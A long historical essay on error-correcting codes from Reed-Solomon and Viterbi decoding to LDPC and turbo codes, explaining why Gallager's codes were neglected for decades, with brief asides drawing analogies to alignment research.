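Reed-Solomon codes succeeded where errors come in bursts. If noise corrupts all eight bits of one byte, the decoder has only one wrong symbol to correct. Scattered errors are much harder to correct, since a single flipped bit makes a whole byte wrong. On a channel that flips 1 percent of its bits at random, about 20 of the 255 bytes in a Voyager block would be wrong, and the code can correct only 16. Decoding would usually fail, even though the code's rate of 0.87 is below the channel's capacity of 0.92.

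For the 1977 Voyager mission, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory avoided this problem by combining the Reed-Solomon code with a different kind of code that handled the noisy signal first. The Reed-Solomon decoder needed special hardware and could process about a million bits per second. The compact disc standard followed in 1980, with two short Reed-Solomon codes that each add four check bytes to a block and can correct any two wrong bytes. Dougherty also lists DVDs, Blu-ray discs and QR codes among the uses of Reed-Solomon codes, which Costello and Forney thought in 2006 were probably the most widely deployed codes in the world. Being able to correct any pattern of a few errors is valuable on a disc, where the raw error rate is fairly low and a scratch does not behave like random noise.

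### The "coding is dead" workshop

Most of these applications were still in the future when communication theorists met for a workshop in St. Petersburg, Florida. Costello and Forney date the workshop to April 1971, but Forney's personal history, *The Viterbi Algorithm*, puts it in 1970, and no written record seems to have survived. The best-known talk was by Ned Weldon, who had written a textbook on algebraic codes with Peterson. According to a column that the engineer Bob Lucky wrote many years later, Weldon argued that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group, cut off from reality for too long. His only slide showed rats that psychologists had kept crowded in a pen.

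Critics also had practical objections. Farrell (1990), in *Coding as a cure for communication calamities*, recalls that they thought any code good enough to be useful was too complicated to build, and saw few real applications. Irwin Jacobs, a founder of Linkabit, answered Weldon by standing up in the back row, holding out an integrated circuit, and telling the audience that it was the future of coding. Forney believes the circuit was a 4-bit shift register. Berlekamp made much the same point as Jacobs.

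Jacobs was right about the direction, but the hardware was not ready. In *Andrew Viterbi Interview* (Viterbi and West, 2006), Viterbi, another Linkabit founder, recalls that the company struggled between 1972 and 1975 to make a chip with about 100 gates for one part of a decoder. Several suppliers failed to deliver, and the project "almost bankrupted the company".

Costello and Forney conclude that Weldon and Jacobs both had a point. Algebraic coding had reached diminishing returns as a route to capacity, and other kinds of codes later overtook it. Circuits also became about a million times faster over the next 35 years, making it possible to run almost any decoder whose number of operations grew only as a power of the block length. With Berlekamp's algorithm, that speedup would allow a minimum distance a thousand times larger, but a decoder that compares every codeword could handle only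 20 more message bits, because a million is about 2²⁰.

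## 1955 to 1992: Codes designed around a workable decoder

While the algebraists looked for codes with large minimum distances, a group at MIT kept Shannon's standard of a low average error rate on a noisy channel and looked for codes that a machine could decode. Peter Elias, who joined the MIT faculty in 1953, set the direction by asking how much structure he could add to a random code before its performance suffered.

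### Structure that costs nothing

Elias (1954) described his first method in *Error-Free Coding*. The sender arranges message bits in a grid, adds check bits to each row and column, and continues in the same way along further dimensions. The receiver corrects errors along one dimension at a time. With Hamming codes in every dimension, the method can make errors as rare as desired while keeping the rate above zero, but the rate is well below capacity.

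Elias published a second paper in 1955. *Peter Elias* (Gallager, 2008), a memoir by a former student, ranks it as perhaps the most influential early paper in the field after Shannon's own. Elias considered only the binary symmetric channel. He calculated how often the average code of a given length and rate fails under optimal decoding, and how rarely the best possible code could fail. Both probabilities fall exponentially as the blocks get longer, and they are nearly the same over a wide range of rates up to capacity. There was therefore little to gain from searching for the best code, and the remaining problem was to find codes with simple decoders.

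This paper proves that using parity equations does not reduce average performance. For blocks of 1,000 bits that carry 400 message bits, a 400-by-1,000 table of bits specifies how each message bit affects each transmitted bit, but decoding is still hard in general. Engineers who chose codes for their simple decoders usually got codes much worse than average, and Gallager recalls a popular saying of the time, "all codes are good except those we can find."

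The 1955 paper also introduced convolutional codes, which process a continuous stream instead of separate blocks. Forney gave a small example in *Coding and its application in space communications* (1970). The encoder sends each message bit along with one parity bit, which is the sum of the current message bit and the message bits from one, four and six steps earlier, again with 1 + 1 = 0. A single 1 in a stream of 0s produces the parity bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, so each message bit affects parity bits over seven steps. The encoder needs only a short memory and an adder. Elias proved that convolutional codes are also as good on average as random codes if the memory is long and the connections can change over time.

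### Searching a tree of messages

Each new message bit can be 0 or 1, so the possible outputs of a convolutional encoder form a tree that branches at every step. Around 1957, Jack Wozencraft of MIT devised sequential decoding, a way to decode without searching the whole tree.

The decoder guesses the message bit by bit, works out what the encoder would have sent, and compares this with what arrived. On a channel that flips 11 percent of its bits, the encoding of a correct guess differs from the received bits in about 11 percent of positions, while the encoding of a wrong guess soon differs in about half. The decoder keeps a running score of the agreement, and when the score drops, it backs up and tries other guesses.

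Because the decoder usually visits only a small part of the tree, the code can have a long memory, so a wrong path is very unlikely to keep a good score. But the amount of work is unpredictable. Without noise, the decoder makes one guess per bit, but according to Forney it could need "literally millions" for a single short segment. Meanwhile, new data have to wait in a buffer, and if the buffer overflows, the decoder skips ahead and leaves a section undecoded. These overflows generally caused more errors than wrong decisions did.

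### The cutoff rate

The average amount of work per bit stays bounded only below a certain rate, the computational cutoff rate R₀. For the binary symmetric channel

R₀ = 1 − log₂(1 + 2√(p(1 − p))).

At p = 0.11 this is about 0.30, while the capacity is about 0.50.

Arıkan (2015), in *On the Origin of Polar Coding*, explains the cutoff with a simplified decoder that proposes codewords in order of likelihood until it reaches the right one. Suppose the code is random, and compare the right codeword with one wrong codeword. Positions where the two agree do nothing to tell them apart. Each position where they differ reduces the bound on the chance of confusing them by a factor of 2√(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.63 at p = 0.11. Half of the positions differ on average, so the mean factor per position is (1 + 2√(p(1 − p)))/2, which equals 2^(−R₀). The chance that this wrong codeword looks at least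 as likely as the right one is therefore at most 2^(−nR₀). With about 2^(nR) wrong codewords, the average number of wrong guesses is at most

2^(nR) × 2^(−nR₀) = 2^(n(R − R₀)).

The average number of wrong guesses shrinks toward zero as n grows if the rate is below R₀. Above R₀ it grows exponentially, whatever the code. At a rate of 0.4 and n = 1,000, it is about 2^101.

The average is so high because of rare bad stretches of noise, even though a rate of 0.4 is comfortably below capacity and an optimal decoder would almost always be right. Suppose a random code carries 40 message bits in each block of 100. The channel flips 11 bits in a typical block, and the chance that at least one wrong codeword then fits as well as the right one is about 1 in 7,000. But about once in 45,000 blocks the channel flips 26 bits or more, and then roughly a million wrong codewords fit at least as well. In longer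 blocks such bad stretches are rarer, but the number of wrong codewords that fit grows faster than the probability of a bad stretch falls.

On the Gaussian channel with unlimited bandwidth, the limit for sequential decoding is exactly 3 dB above Shannon's, or about twice the power. Forney described sequential decoding in 1970 as the best-performing practical technique for such channels, and many engineers came to treat its limit as the real one. Saleh and Salz (1987), in *On the Computational Cutoff Rate, R0 for the Peak-Power-Limited Gaussian Channel*, called the cutoff rate R₀ a "practical measure of the maximum reliable data rate" and capacity an "idealized theoretical limit". Using R₀ also made the design of good signals a much more tractable mathematical problem. Burr, in the 2001 review *Turbo-codes*, also recalls the belief that the practical limit was a few decibels short of Shannon's.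 According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people long regarded the problem of finding decodable codes close to the Shannon limit as "practically insoluble".

But no one had proved a converse showing that every practical decoder had to stop at R₀. The coding theorist James Massey found a simple case in which a different arrangement of decoders raised the cutoff. His channel carries one of four symbols at a time and erases half of them at random, so its capacity is 1 bit per use. With a single sequential decoder, the cutoff rate is about 0.68. Massey relabelled each symbol as a pair of bits and gave the first and second bits separate encoders and decoders. The two cutoff rates add up to about 0.83, although the channel is the same.

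Massey's trick does not work on every channel, but a scheme by Mark Pinsker is much more general. *From Sequential Decoding to Channel Polarization and Back Again* (Arıkan, 2019) describes how Pinsker used a block code to remove most of the errors before a bank of sequential decoders dealt with the rest. At any rate below capacity, the average work per bit then stays below a constant, however low the target error probability. The constant is enormous because it includes the work of optimally decoding a randomly chosen block code, so the scheme was useless in practice. But it proved that the cutoff rate limits one way of decoding, not decoding in general, and Arıkan's later work on polar codes began as an attempt to get past the cutoff with a reasonable amount of computation. By analogy, if one family of alignment methods stops improving, that alone is weak evidence that other methods will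 stop at the same point.

### The Viterbi algorithm

In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published another way to decode convolutional codes, as a step in a proof about their error probabilities. The method discards candidate messages that can no longer be the most likely one.

The encoder in Forney's example remembers six message bits. If two candidate messages end in the same six bits, the encoder will send the same bits for any continuation they share. The candidate that fits the received data better so far will therefore still fit better at the end, and the decoder can drop the other. The last six bits have 2⁶ = 64 possible values, called states, so the decoder has to keep only 64 candidates, the best one for each state. The next message bit turns these into 128 candidates, two for each state, and the decoder again keeps the better of each pair. For a message of 1,000 bits, this takes about 64,000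 comparisons, while a direct search would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages. The decoder gets the same result as optimal decoding and can use soft decisions with almost no extra work.

Viterbi did not realize this at first. He described the algorithm in his paper as "clearly suboptimal" and impractical because of its storage requirements. Forney quotes him as saying that the algorithm came out of his teaching, because he found information theory difficult to teach and started developing tools for it. Viterbi also recalled being somewhat discouraged from publishing the details until Massey, who reviewed the paper, urged him to include them.

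Forney, then at a small company called Codex, drew the states and the paths between them as a diagram and saw that the algorithm always finds the most likely message. In 1968 Jim Omura showed that the algorithm was a case of dynamic programming, a standard method in control theory. Neither thought it was practical yet. The number of states doubles with each bit of memory, and Omura concluded that the method was impractical for the long memories that the capacity theorems required.

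Jerry Heller at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried short memories instead. In simulations in 1968 and 1969, he found that a code with only 64 states gained about 6 dB, which cuts the required power to a quarter. Forney still predicted in a 1970 article that sequential decoding would probably be the "general-purpose workhorse" for space channels, and suggested the Viterbi algorithm for fast systems with modest error requirements, such as digitized television. He later called the prediction embarrassing. Linkabit's prototype filled a rack, but by 1971 the company had a 64-state decoder that handled 2 million bits per second. That year, Heller and Jacobs argued that the Viterbi algorithm would often be preferable, partly because it was less sensitive to variations in the channel and the equipment. Linkabit had a fairly inexpensive decoder chip by about 1975, and some thirty years later about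 a billion mobile phones contained Viterbi decoders.

The theorists were right that the algorithm could not reach capacity without a great deal of computation. The largest Viterbi decoder that Forney knew of, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built in the early 1990s, had 16,384 states and 8,192 processing units working in parallel, yet its code had only eight more bits of memory than Heller's. The algorithm succeeded because engineers were satisfied with a large improvement that still left them well short of capacity.

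### Concatenated codes

A different proposal came much closer, in theory, to what Shannon had promised. In his doctoral thesis, *Concatenated Codes*, published as a book the next year, Forney (1965) argued that the decoding problem had kept codes out of real systems. He suggested accepting codes 10 to 100 times longer than Shannon's theorem required if they were easier to decode.

His method uses two codes. The outer encoder adds check symbols to the message, and the inner encoder then turns each symbol into a short block of bits. At the receiver, the inner decoder picks the most likely symbol for each block, and the outer decoder treats any mistake as a single wrong symbol.

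Costello and Forney give an example with 44 message bits, divided into eleven groups of four. A Reed-Solomon code adds four more groups, and Hamming's seven-digit code encodes each of the 15 groups separately, for 105 transmitted bits in total. The combined code has a minimum distance of 15, so an optimal decoder could correct any seven errors. The two-stage decoder, which decodes each Hamming block and then the Reed-Solomon code, cannot always correct six. If three Hamming blocks contain two errors each, the first stage decodes all three incorrectly, and the Reed-Solomon code can correct only two. But if 13 blocks contain one error each and the channel flips every bit of the other two, the decoder corrects all 27 errors. The two-stage decoder gives up part of the guarantee that the algebraists valued, in return for speed and the ability to correct many patterns with far more errors than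 half the minimum distance.

To approach capacity, the designer chooses a good inner code with a rate slightly below capacity and decodes it by brute force. If the blocks are long enough, the decoder gets only a small fraction of them wrong, and a Reed-Solomon code with a rate close to 1 can correct those. The overall rate is the product of the two rates, so it can be as close to capacity as desired.

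Brute force is feasible here because the inner blocks are very short compared with the whole codeword. If each block carries 20 message bits, the decoder compares it with 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inner codewords. A Reed-Solomon code over 20-bit symbols can be about a million symbols long, so the number of inner blocks is about the same as the number of comparisons for each block. The total work of inner decoding therefore grows roughly as the square of the overall length, and Reed-Solomon decoding also takes polynomial time.

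The designer can find the inner code by brute force too. Instead of trying every possible codebook, the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare search only parity codes whose tables have the same entry all along each diagonal. For 20 message bits in blocks of 50, that leaves 69 free entries instead of 1,000, and the best of these codes is still good enough for the proof. An ordinary computer could not test all 2⁶⁹ such codes, but their number grows only as a power of the length of the outer code. Forney thus showed that at any fixed rate below capacity, the error probability can fall exponentially with block length while the decoding work grows only polynomially.

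But the rate has to stay fixed. *Polar Codes* (Guruswami and Xia, 2013) examines what happens as the rate approaches capacity. If ε is the gap between the two, the length of the inner blocks must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε², and the work of decoding them by brute force grows exponentially with that length. Suppose inner blocks with 30 message bits achieve a certain gap. The decoder compares about a billion codewords per block, which is feasible. Halving the gap takes about four times the length, or 120 message bits and about 10³⁶ codewords. Halving it again takes 480 message bits and about 10¹⁴⁴ codewords. Another version of the scheme avoids the search for a good inner code, but its outer code has to be exponentially long, which causes a huge delay.

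Theoretical computer scientists usually count polynomial time as efficient, and by that standard Forney had solved Shannon's problem by the mid-1960s. Engineers still had no way to build a system close to capacity, because Forney's theorem bounded how decoding time grows with block length but not how it grows as the rate approaches capacity. An idealized alignment proposal could plausibly go through a similar stage, in which someone replaces an impossible computation with a polynomial one that still takes far too long at the quality people need.

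### The deep-space record

Concatenation became useful when engineers replaced the brute-force inner code with a convolutional code and a Viterbi decoder. They first used these systems, and most other powerful codes of the period, in deep space. Forney explained in a 1970 article that telephone and radio links on Earth tended to have errors in bursts, which did not fit the theorems' assumptions. He mentioned one channel whose errors came mostly from a noisy Coke machine near the receiver. Noise on a space link closely fit the Gaussian model. Bandwidth was also plentiful, the complicated decoder could stay on the ground, and saving one decibel was often worth millions of dollars.

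Costello and Forney give the coding gains, meaning the reduction in energy per message bit compared with a system without coding, at the error rate each system was aiming for:

| System | Code and decoder | Coding gain | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer 9, 1968 | Convolutional code with 20 bits of memory, sequential decoding | 3.3 dB | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Mariner, 1969 | 32-bit Reed-Muller code, optimal soft-decision decoding | 2.2 dB | 5 × 10⁻³ |
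| NASA standard, 1970s | 64-state convolutional code inside a Reed-Solomon code | 7.3 dB | 10⁻⁵ |
| Galileo, 1990s | 16,384-state convolutional code inside several Reed-Solomon codes | 10.2 dB | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The gains are not directly comparable, because a system without coding needs much more energy to meet a stricter error target, so a code can save more. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, Mariner's code gains about 3.8 dB, and the NASA standard gains 3.5 dB more than that.

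Pioneer's decoder was a program on a small general-purpose computer with a 1 MHz clock. It could keep up because the spacecraft sent at most 512 bits per second. Pioneer's code had 20 bits of memory and therefore about a million states, far too many for the Viterbi algorithm. Mariner's receiver compared the received signal with all 64 codewords, using a fast method that shared much of the arithmetic between the comparisons.

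The NASA standard, which Voyager used, was about 2.5 dB from the Shannon limit at its rate of 0.437, so it needed nearly 80 percent more power than the minimum. When a Viterbi decoder makes a mistake, it usually gets several bits wrong in a row. The designers shuffled the order of the symbols between the two encoders so that the receiver could spread each burst of errors over several Reed-Solomon blocks.

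In the standard system, information passed only from the inner decoder to the outer one. *Coding Beyond the Computational Cutoff Rate* (Collins, 1989), a Caltech doctoral thesis, proposed sending some information back, and Erik Paaske independently proposed a similar scheme. Both schemes used several Reed-Solomon codes of different strengths. Once the strongest codes had corrected their symbols, the Viterbi decoder could treat those bits as known and decode the remaining bits again. A few rounds gained about 1 dB.

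Galileo needed that improvement when its main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter. Engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft's computers with a new concatenated code, and the receiver on Earth used repeated decoding. The new system needed an energy per message bit of about 0.8 dB relative to the noise density, which was lower than the supposed practical limit of 1.4 dB for sequential decoding. The Shannon limit is −1.6 dB with unlimited bandwidth, and the system was about 2 dB from the Shannon limit for its own rate. Forney describes this performance as the world record before turbo codes.

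## 1960 to 1995: Gallager's codes and why they were overlooked

In 1960, Elias's student Robert Gallager, who later wrote the memoir of Elias, introduced low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in his MIT doctoral thesis. These codes would eventually beat the record that Galileo's engineers set more than thirty years after the thesis. Each parity equation in an LDPC code involves only a few bits, which makes a fast, approximate decoder possible. Hardly anyone used or studied the codes until the mid-1990s.

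### Codes made of short equations

*Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1963), an expanded version of the thesis, includes an example with blocks of 20 bits. A string is a codeword if each of these 15 groups of positions contains an even number of 1s:

| First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 1, 6, 12, 18 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 6, 10, 17 | 2, 7, 11, 16 |
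| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 3, 7, 14, 18 | 3, 8, 13, 19 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16 | 4, 11, 15, 19 | 4, 9, 14, 17 |
| 17, 18, 19, 20 | 8, 12, 16, 20 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |

Gallager wrote this as a parity-check matrix, a table with a row for each equation, a column for each bit, and a 1 wherever an equation involves a bit. Each row has four 1s and each column has three. In a code of the same type with 1,000 bits, only 0.4 percent of the entries would be 1s, which is why the codes are called "low density". Two of the 15 equations follow from the others, so choosing seven bits fixes the remaining 13, and the code has 2^7 = 128 codewords. In general, if each bit appears in j equations and each equation has k bits, the rate is at least 1 − j/k.

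The easiest errors to correct are erasures, where the receiver knows which bits are missing. Suppose the sender transmits 1010 1010 0011 0000 0011, and this arrives:

??10 ???0 0011 0000 0011

The receiver looks for equations with exactly one unknown and finds two. In the group 3, 7, 14, 18, the known bits are 1, 0 and 0, so bit 7 must be 1. In the group 5, 10, 15, 20, they are 0, 0 and 1, so bit 5 must be 1. With those two bits filled in, three more equations have a single unknown. The group 1, 5, 9, 13 gives a 1 for bit 1, the group 5, 6, 7, 8 gives a 0 for bit 6, and the group 2, 7, 11, 16 gives a 0 for bit 2. The receiver has now recovered the whole block without comparing any codewords.

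This shortcut can fail even when a solution exists. If bits 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11 are missing, every equation that involves any of them involves at least two, so the receiver can't start. The equations still determine all eight bits, but the receiver has to solve them together, and the work grows roughly as the cube of the number of missing bits.

Flipped bits are harder to correct because the receiver does not know where they are. Short equations help here too. Suppose the channel flips 5 percent of bits and an equation involves six bits. Five of those bits contain an odd number of flips about 20 percent of the time, so the receiver can use them to predict the sixth correctly about 80 percent of the time. If the equation involved 500 bits, as in a typical random parity code of length 1,000, the prediction would be no better than chance.

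The equations have to be the sparse part, though. In *Lecture 22* of an MIT course, Forney explains that if each message bit affected only a few transmitted bits, the code would be poor, because changing one message bit would give another codeword differing in only a few positions. With short equations, the codewords can still be far apart. Gallager chose the group of bits in each equation mostly at random, to keep the code close to the random codes that Shannon had shown to be good.

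### Passing reliabilities between bits and equations

Gallager's simpler decoder for flipped bits checks all the equations, flips every bit that appears in more than a fixed number of failed equations, and repeats. If the channel flips only bit 1 of the 20-bit code, all three equations containing that bit fail, and every other bit appears in at most one failed equation.

The better decoder, now known as message passing or belief propagation, tracks the probability that each bit is a 1. The channel readings supply the starting values, so the decoder can use soft decisions. Consider the group 1, 2, 3, 4, and let P₂, P₃ and P₄ be the probabilities that bits 2, 3 and 4 are 1s. The chance that these three bits contain an even number of 1s, which would make bit 1 a 0, is

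(1 + (1 − 2P₂)(1 − 2P₃)(1 − 2P₄)) / 2.

If all three probabilities are 0.1, this is 0.756, so the odds that bit 1 is a 0 are about 3.1 to 1. If any of the three is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, and the equation provides no information about bit 1.

The decoder combines evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose the channel reading for bit 1 favors a 1 by 60 to 40, while each of the bit's three equations favors a 0 by 3.1 to 1. The combined odds are (40/60) × 3.1³, or about 20 to 1 in favor of a 0.

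The decoder does this for every bit, then repeats with the improved estimates, so evidence from distant parts of the block gradually reaches each bit. When it passes an estimate of a bit to an equation, it leaves out the evidence that came from that equation. The work per bit in each round does not depend on the block length, because each bit appears in only j equations and each equation contains only k bits.

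Multiplying odds is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and loops make them dependent. In the 20-bit code, bits 1 and 2 share an equation, bits 2 and 6 share another, and bits 6 and 1 share a third. In the second round, the readings for bits 10 and 17 influence bit 1 through both bit 2 and bit 6, so the decoder counts them twice. In the third round, bit 1's own reading comes back around the loop as if it were new evidence. In an interview with MIT News, Forney compared this to a rumor mill, in which people who keep hearing a rumor from the same sources can come to believe it.

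Longer blocks delay the problem only slightly. With three equations per bit and six bits per equation, the number of bits that influence an estimate grows about tenfold in each round. A block of 1,000 bits therefore allows at most two rounds before some evidence repeats, and a block of a million bits allows at most five. Using codes without loops is not an option either, since Costello and Forney explain that such codes cannot be much easier to decode than with the Viterbi algorithm. Gallager kept iterating anyway because he assumed that the dependencies would have little effect and would partly cancel out.

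### What Gallager proved and what he had to guess

Gallager's strongest proofs were for optimal decoding, which nobody could carry out for long blocks. He showed that the minimum distance of a typical code grows in proportion to the block length if each bit is in at least three equations, but at most logarithmically if each bit is in only two. He also showed that over a range of noise levels, a typical LDPC code fails about as rarely as the best possible code of a slightly higher rate.

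Gallager also proved that, with a fixed number of bits per equation, his codes cannot get arbitrarily close to capacity under any decoder. For rate 1/2 and six bits per equation, his theorem implies that reliable decoding is impossible when the channel flips more than about 10.2 percent of bits, compared with Shannon's limit of about 11 percent. Longer equations would narrow the gap, but they are harder to decode by message passing.

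Gallager could prove much less about the practical decoder. He showed that a simplified version makes errors arbitrarily rare in long blocks of the same rate-1/2 code if the channel flips less than 3.95 percent of bits, a bound he called very weak. Using an IBM 7090 computer, he calculated how the reliabilities would change from step to step without loops and found that the full decoder could handle 7 percent. The cutoff rate at that noise level is about 0.41, below the code's rate of 1/2, so a simple decoder could work at a rate that many people thought impossible. Gallager wrote that such figures "disprove the common conjecture" about the cutoff rate.

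Gallager had to find out by experiment how well the decoder would do once loops began to matter. The 7090 took about 0.1 seconds per round for a block of about 500 bits. If decoding took ten rounds, a failure rate of one block in a million would mean more than eleven days of computing per observed failure. He therefore simulated only channels noisy enough to keep the error probability above 10⁻⁴, and many points on his graphs were based on one or two failed blocks.

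The results were still impressive. On a Gaussian channel, a rate-1/2 code with blocks of only 504 bits reached a bit error rate of 10⁻³ with 4.4 dB less power than an uncoded system, which put it about 2.4 dB from the Shannon limit. The NASA standard of the 1970s was about as far from its own limit, though at a much stricter error rate of 10⁻⁵. When decoding failed on the binary symmetric channel, the decoder almost always reached no codeword at all rather than a wrong one, so the receiver could request the block again.

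Gallager described the codes as one of the "three or four most promising approaches", not as a solution to Shannon's problem. He called for more experiments but expected that further mathematical analysis would "probably be fruitless". Decades later, he told MIT News that he had had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but had also suspected that they might not be. He remembered showing that sufficiently complicated versions could reach capacity, though probably nobody would ever decode them.

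### Explanations for the neglect

Coding theorists overlooked Gallager's codes even though the work was easy to find. Gallager published a journal paper in 1962 and a monograph a year later, and Horstein's *Review of 'Low-Density Parity-Check Codes'* (1964) covered the monograph in the field's main journal. According to the Marconi Society's *Robert G. Gallager*, Berlekamp included the 1962 paper in a 1974 volume of key papers in information theory. Berlekamp was a leader of the algebraic school, so even specialists in a rival approach knew of the work.

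The usual explanation is that computers were too slow. An article from the National Academies Press estimates that using the codes would have required thousands of the era's computers. Gallager's simulation handled roughly 250 message bits per second on a room-sized mainframe, at ten rounds of decoding per block. He reported that an experimental system using sequential decoding had already sent about 7,500 bits per second reliably over a telephone circuit. He also sketched a much faster decoder with separate circuits for every bit and equation, but a decade later the company Linkabit was still struggling to get a chip with 100 gates.

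The history of Codex supports this explanation. Forney, who joined the company in 1965 and became its director of research, recalls that it started in 1962 largely to exploit Gallager's patents on LDPC codes and James Massey's on another decoder. He says it "never considered once" using LDPC codes in the 20 years the patents lasted. Few companies could have had a stronger reason to try them. Codex found other products, and the World Science Festival's *Robert Gallager* credits part of its commercial success to Gallager's work on a method of modulation. Its lack of interest in LDPC codes is therefore better seen as evidence that they looked impractical than as a separate cause of their neglect. The patents had expired by the mid-1980s, so they can't have held back other companies after that.

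Slow hardware is a poor explanation for the codes' neglect in later years. In 1981 Michael Tanner published a paper that drew the codes as graphs, with one set of points for bits, another for equations, and a line wherever an equation involves a bit. He generalized the parity equations so that each constraint could itself be a small code, and described message passing for all of these codes. He argued that the decoder suited integrated circuits because it repeats one simple operation in many places at once, and he thought the codes "may well compete with current convolutional techniques" in some applications. Costello and Forney report that Tanner's paper, like Gallager's work, was largely forgotten for many years.

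The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's Viterbi decoder of the early 1990s shows that at least one organization was willing to build a huge decoder to gain a few decibels. Researchers could have repeated Gallager's simulations on ordinary computers well before then. Costello and Forney find it easy to understand why there was little interest in the 1960s and 1970s, but "not so easy to explain" why this continued into the mid-1990s.

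Another possible reason is that nobody had proved that the practical decoder came close to capacity. This may have put off theorists, especially since Gallager had discouraged further analysis. But engineers had adopted the Viterbi algorithm without such a proof, and Western interest in Gallager's codes did not revive after two stronger results. In 1975 the Soviet researchers Victor Zyablov and Mark Pinsker published a result that, according to the Error Correction Zoo, shows that some of these codes can correct a constant fraction of errors with a number of operations that grows only as n log n. Algebraists had wanted this kind of guarantee, and BCH codes could not provide it. In 1982 Grigory Margulis constructed graphs without short loops and applied them to low-density codes.

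*Low‐Density Parity‐Check Codes*, a chapter in the textbook *Error Correction Coding*, suggests that research on concatenated codes also overshadowed Gallager's work. The timing fits, since Forney's thesis on concatenation came only five years after Gallager's. It proved that errors could become exponentially rare with concatenated codes at any fixed rate below capacity, while Gallager had only conjectured this for his practical decoder, and at rates further from capacity. Concatenated codes then worked well in space. Students in the 1970s who learned from the mostly algebraic textbooks could easily have missed LDPC codes. This explains why few people worked on them, but not why researchers trying to close the last 2 dB never tried the codes.

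The belief that practical decoders could not operate above the cutoff rate might explain that, because anyone who held it would have seen little point in looking for one that could. However, Gallager had already published evidence against this belief in the same monograph as the codes. The belief could have kept people from reading the monograph carefully, but anyone who did so could not have gone on believing it. It is also unlikely to have been decisive by the end of the 1980s, when Collins was explicitly trying to exceed the cutoff rate with concatenated codes.

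The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. Experts in the 1960s correctly judged the codes impractical and moved on to methods that worked, and nobody had a particular reason to revisit that judgment as computers improved. Forney calls it "an embarrassment" that he and others who had spent 30 or 35 years in the field did not think to look back at Gallager's work when the technology was ready. The researchers who rediscovered the codes came mostly from physics and computer science. An idealized alignment proposal could be overlooked in the same way if researchers reject it because it needs too much computation and never reconsider it when computing gets cheaper, though one case is little evidence of how likely this is.

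### How unusual was the delay?

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes influential. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the paper's shortfall from that line by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and then added up the results. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. One with no citations for 40 years and then 100 in a single year would score 1,950.

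The scores form a continuous range with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Recognition took at least 46 years for each of the 15 highest-scoring papers. It took 101 years for one of them, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis. Gallager's work, which is not among the 15, was recognized after about 35 years.

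An earlier estimate makes the phenomenon look rarer. According to *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, Glänzel and Garfield found that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 were neglected at first and highly cited later. The two findings are compatible, because at that rate a collection of 22 million papers would still contain nearly 3,000 such papers.

Gallager's case is typical of delayed recognition in some ways. Ke and colleagues found that the top sleeping beauties in physics tended to cluster by topic, and suggested that a premature topic can fail to attract attention even when its authors are well known. That fits a field in which Gallager was a leading figure and Tanner's paper was also overlooked. *Delayed Recognition* lists reasons that other researchers have proposed, including too little promotion by the author and conflict with existing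 theory. Gallager's cautious claims are a plausible example of the first, and the belief in the cutoff rate is a plausible example of the second. The case is less typical in who eventually used the work. About 80 percent of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, whereas LDPC codes became important for the problem Gallager had designed them to solve.

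Neglect is not a sign of quality, however. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the longer a paper has gone with few or no citations, the less likely it is to start attracting them, and that this probability falls rapidly. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's coauthors, told Nature (2015) that a ten-year-old paper with no citations would probably never get any. Gallager's work had a better chance than most neglected papers, since it had a famous author, a published review, a reprint among the field's key papers and a restatement by Tanner, but it was still overlooked for about 35 years.

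## 1993 to 2001: Turbo codes and the near approach to capacity

Gallager's codes were still out of use in 1993, when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima, three engineers from Brest, France, presented a different family called turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. Their rate-1/2 code needed about 17 percent more power than the Shannon limit, while the NASA standard needed nearly 80 percent more than the limit for its own rate. Within eight years, other researchers had revived Gallager's codes and reduced the excess power to less than 1 percent.

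### Two encoders and a shuffle

A turbo encoder sends the message bits along with check bits from two convolutional encoders. The first encoder reads the message in its normal order. The second reads the same bits after an interleaver shuffles them in a fixed, random-looking pattern that the receiver also has. Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima's *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* describes a design in which each encoder stores only four bits, so it has 16 states. Each encoder produces one check bit per message bit, for a total rate of 1/3. The sender then drops half of the check bits from each encoder, which raises the rate to 1/2.

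Both encoders in the turbo code use feedback. The bit that enters the memory is the sum of the new message bit and the four bits already there, again with 1 + 1 = 0. The check bit is the sum of this new memory bit and the oldest of those four. In Forney's convolutional code from 1970, a single 1 in a stream of 0s affects the check bits for only seven steps. In the turbo encoder, it produces the check bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, so changing one message bit changes about two in every five of the check bits that follow.

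Changing two message bits can have a much smaller effect. If the two bits are five steps apart, the second stops the pattern that the first started, and only four check bits change. The shuffle usually moves two such bits thousands of steps apart, so the second encoder produces a long pattern even when the first does not. A block of 65,536 bits has about 65,500 such pairs. After a random shuffle, each pair has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of still being five steps apart, so on average only about two pairs are.

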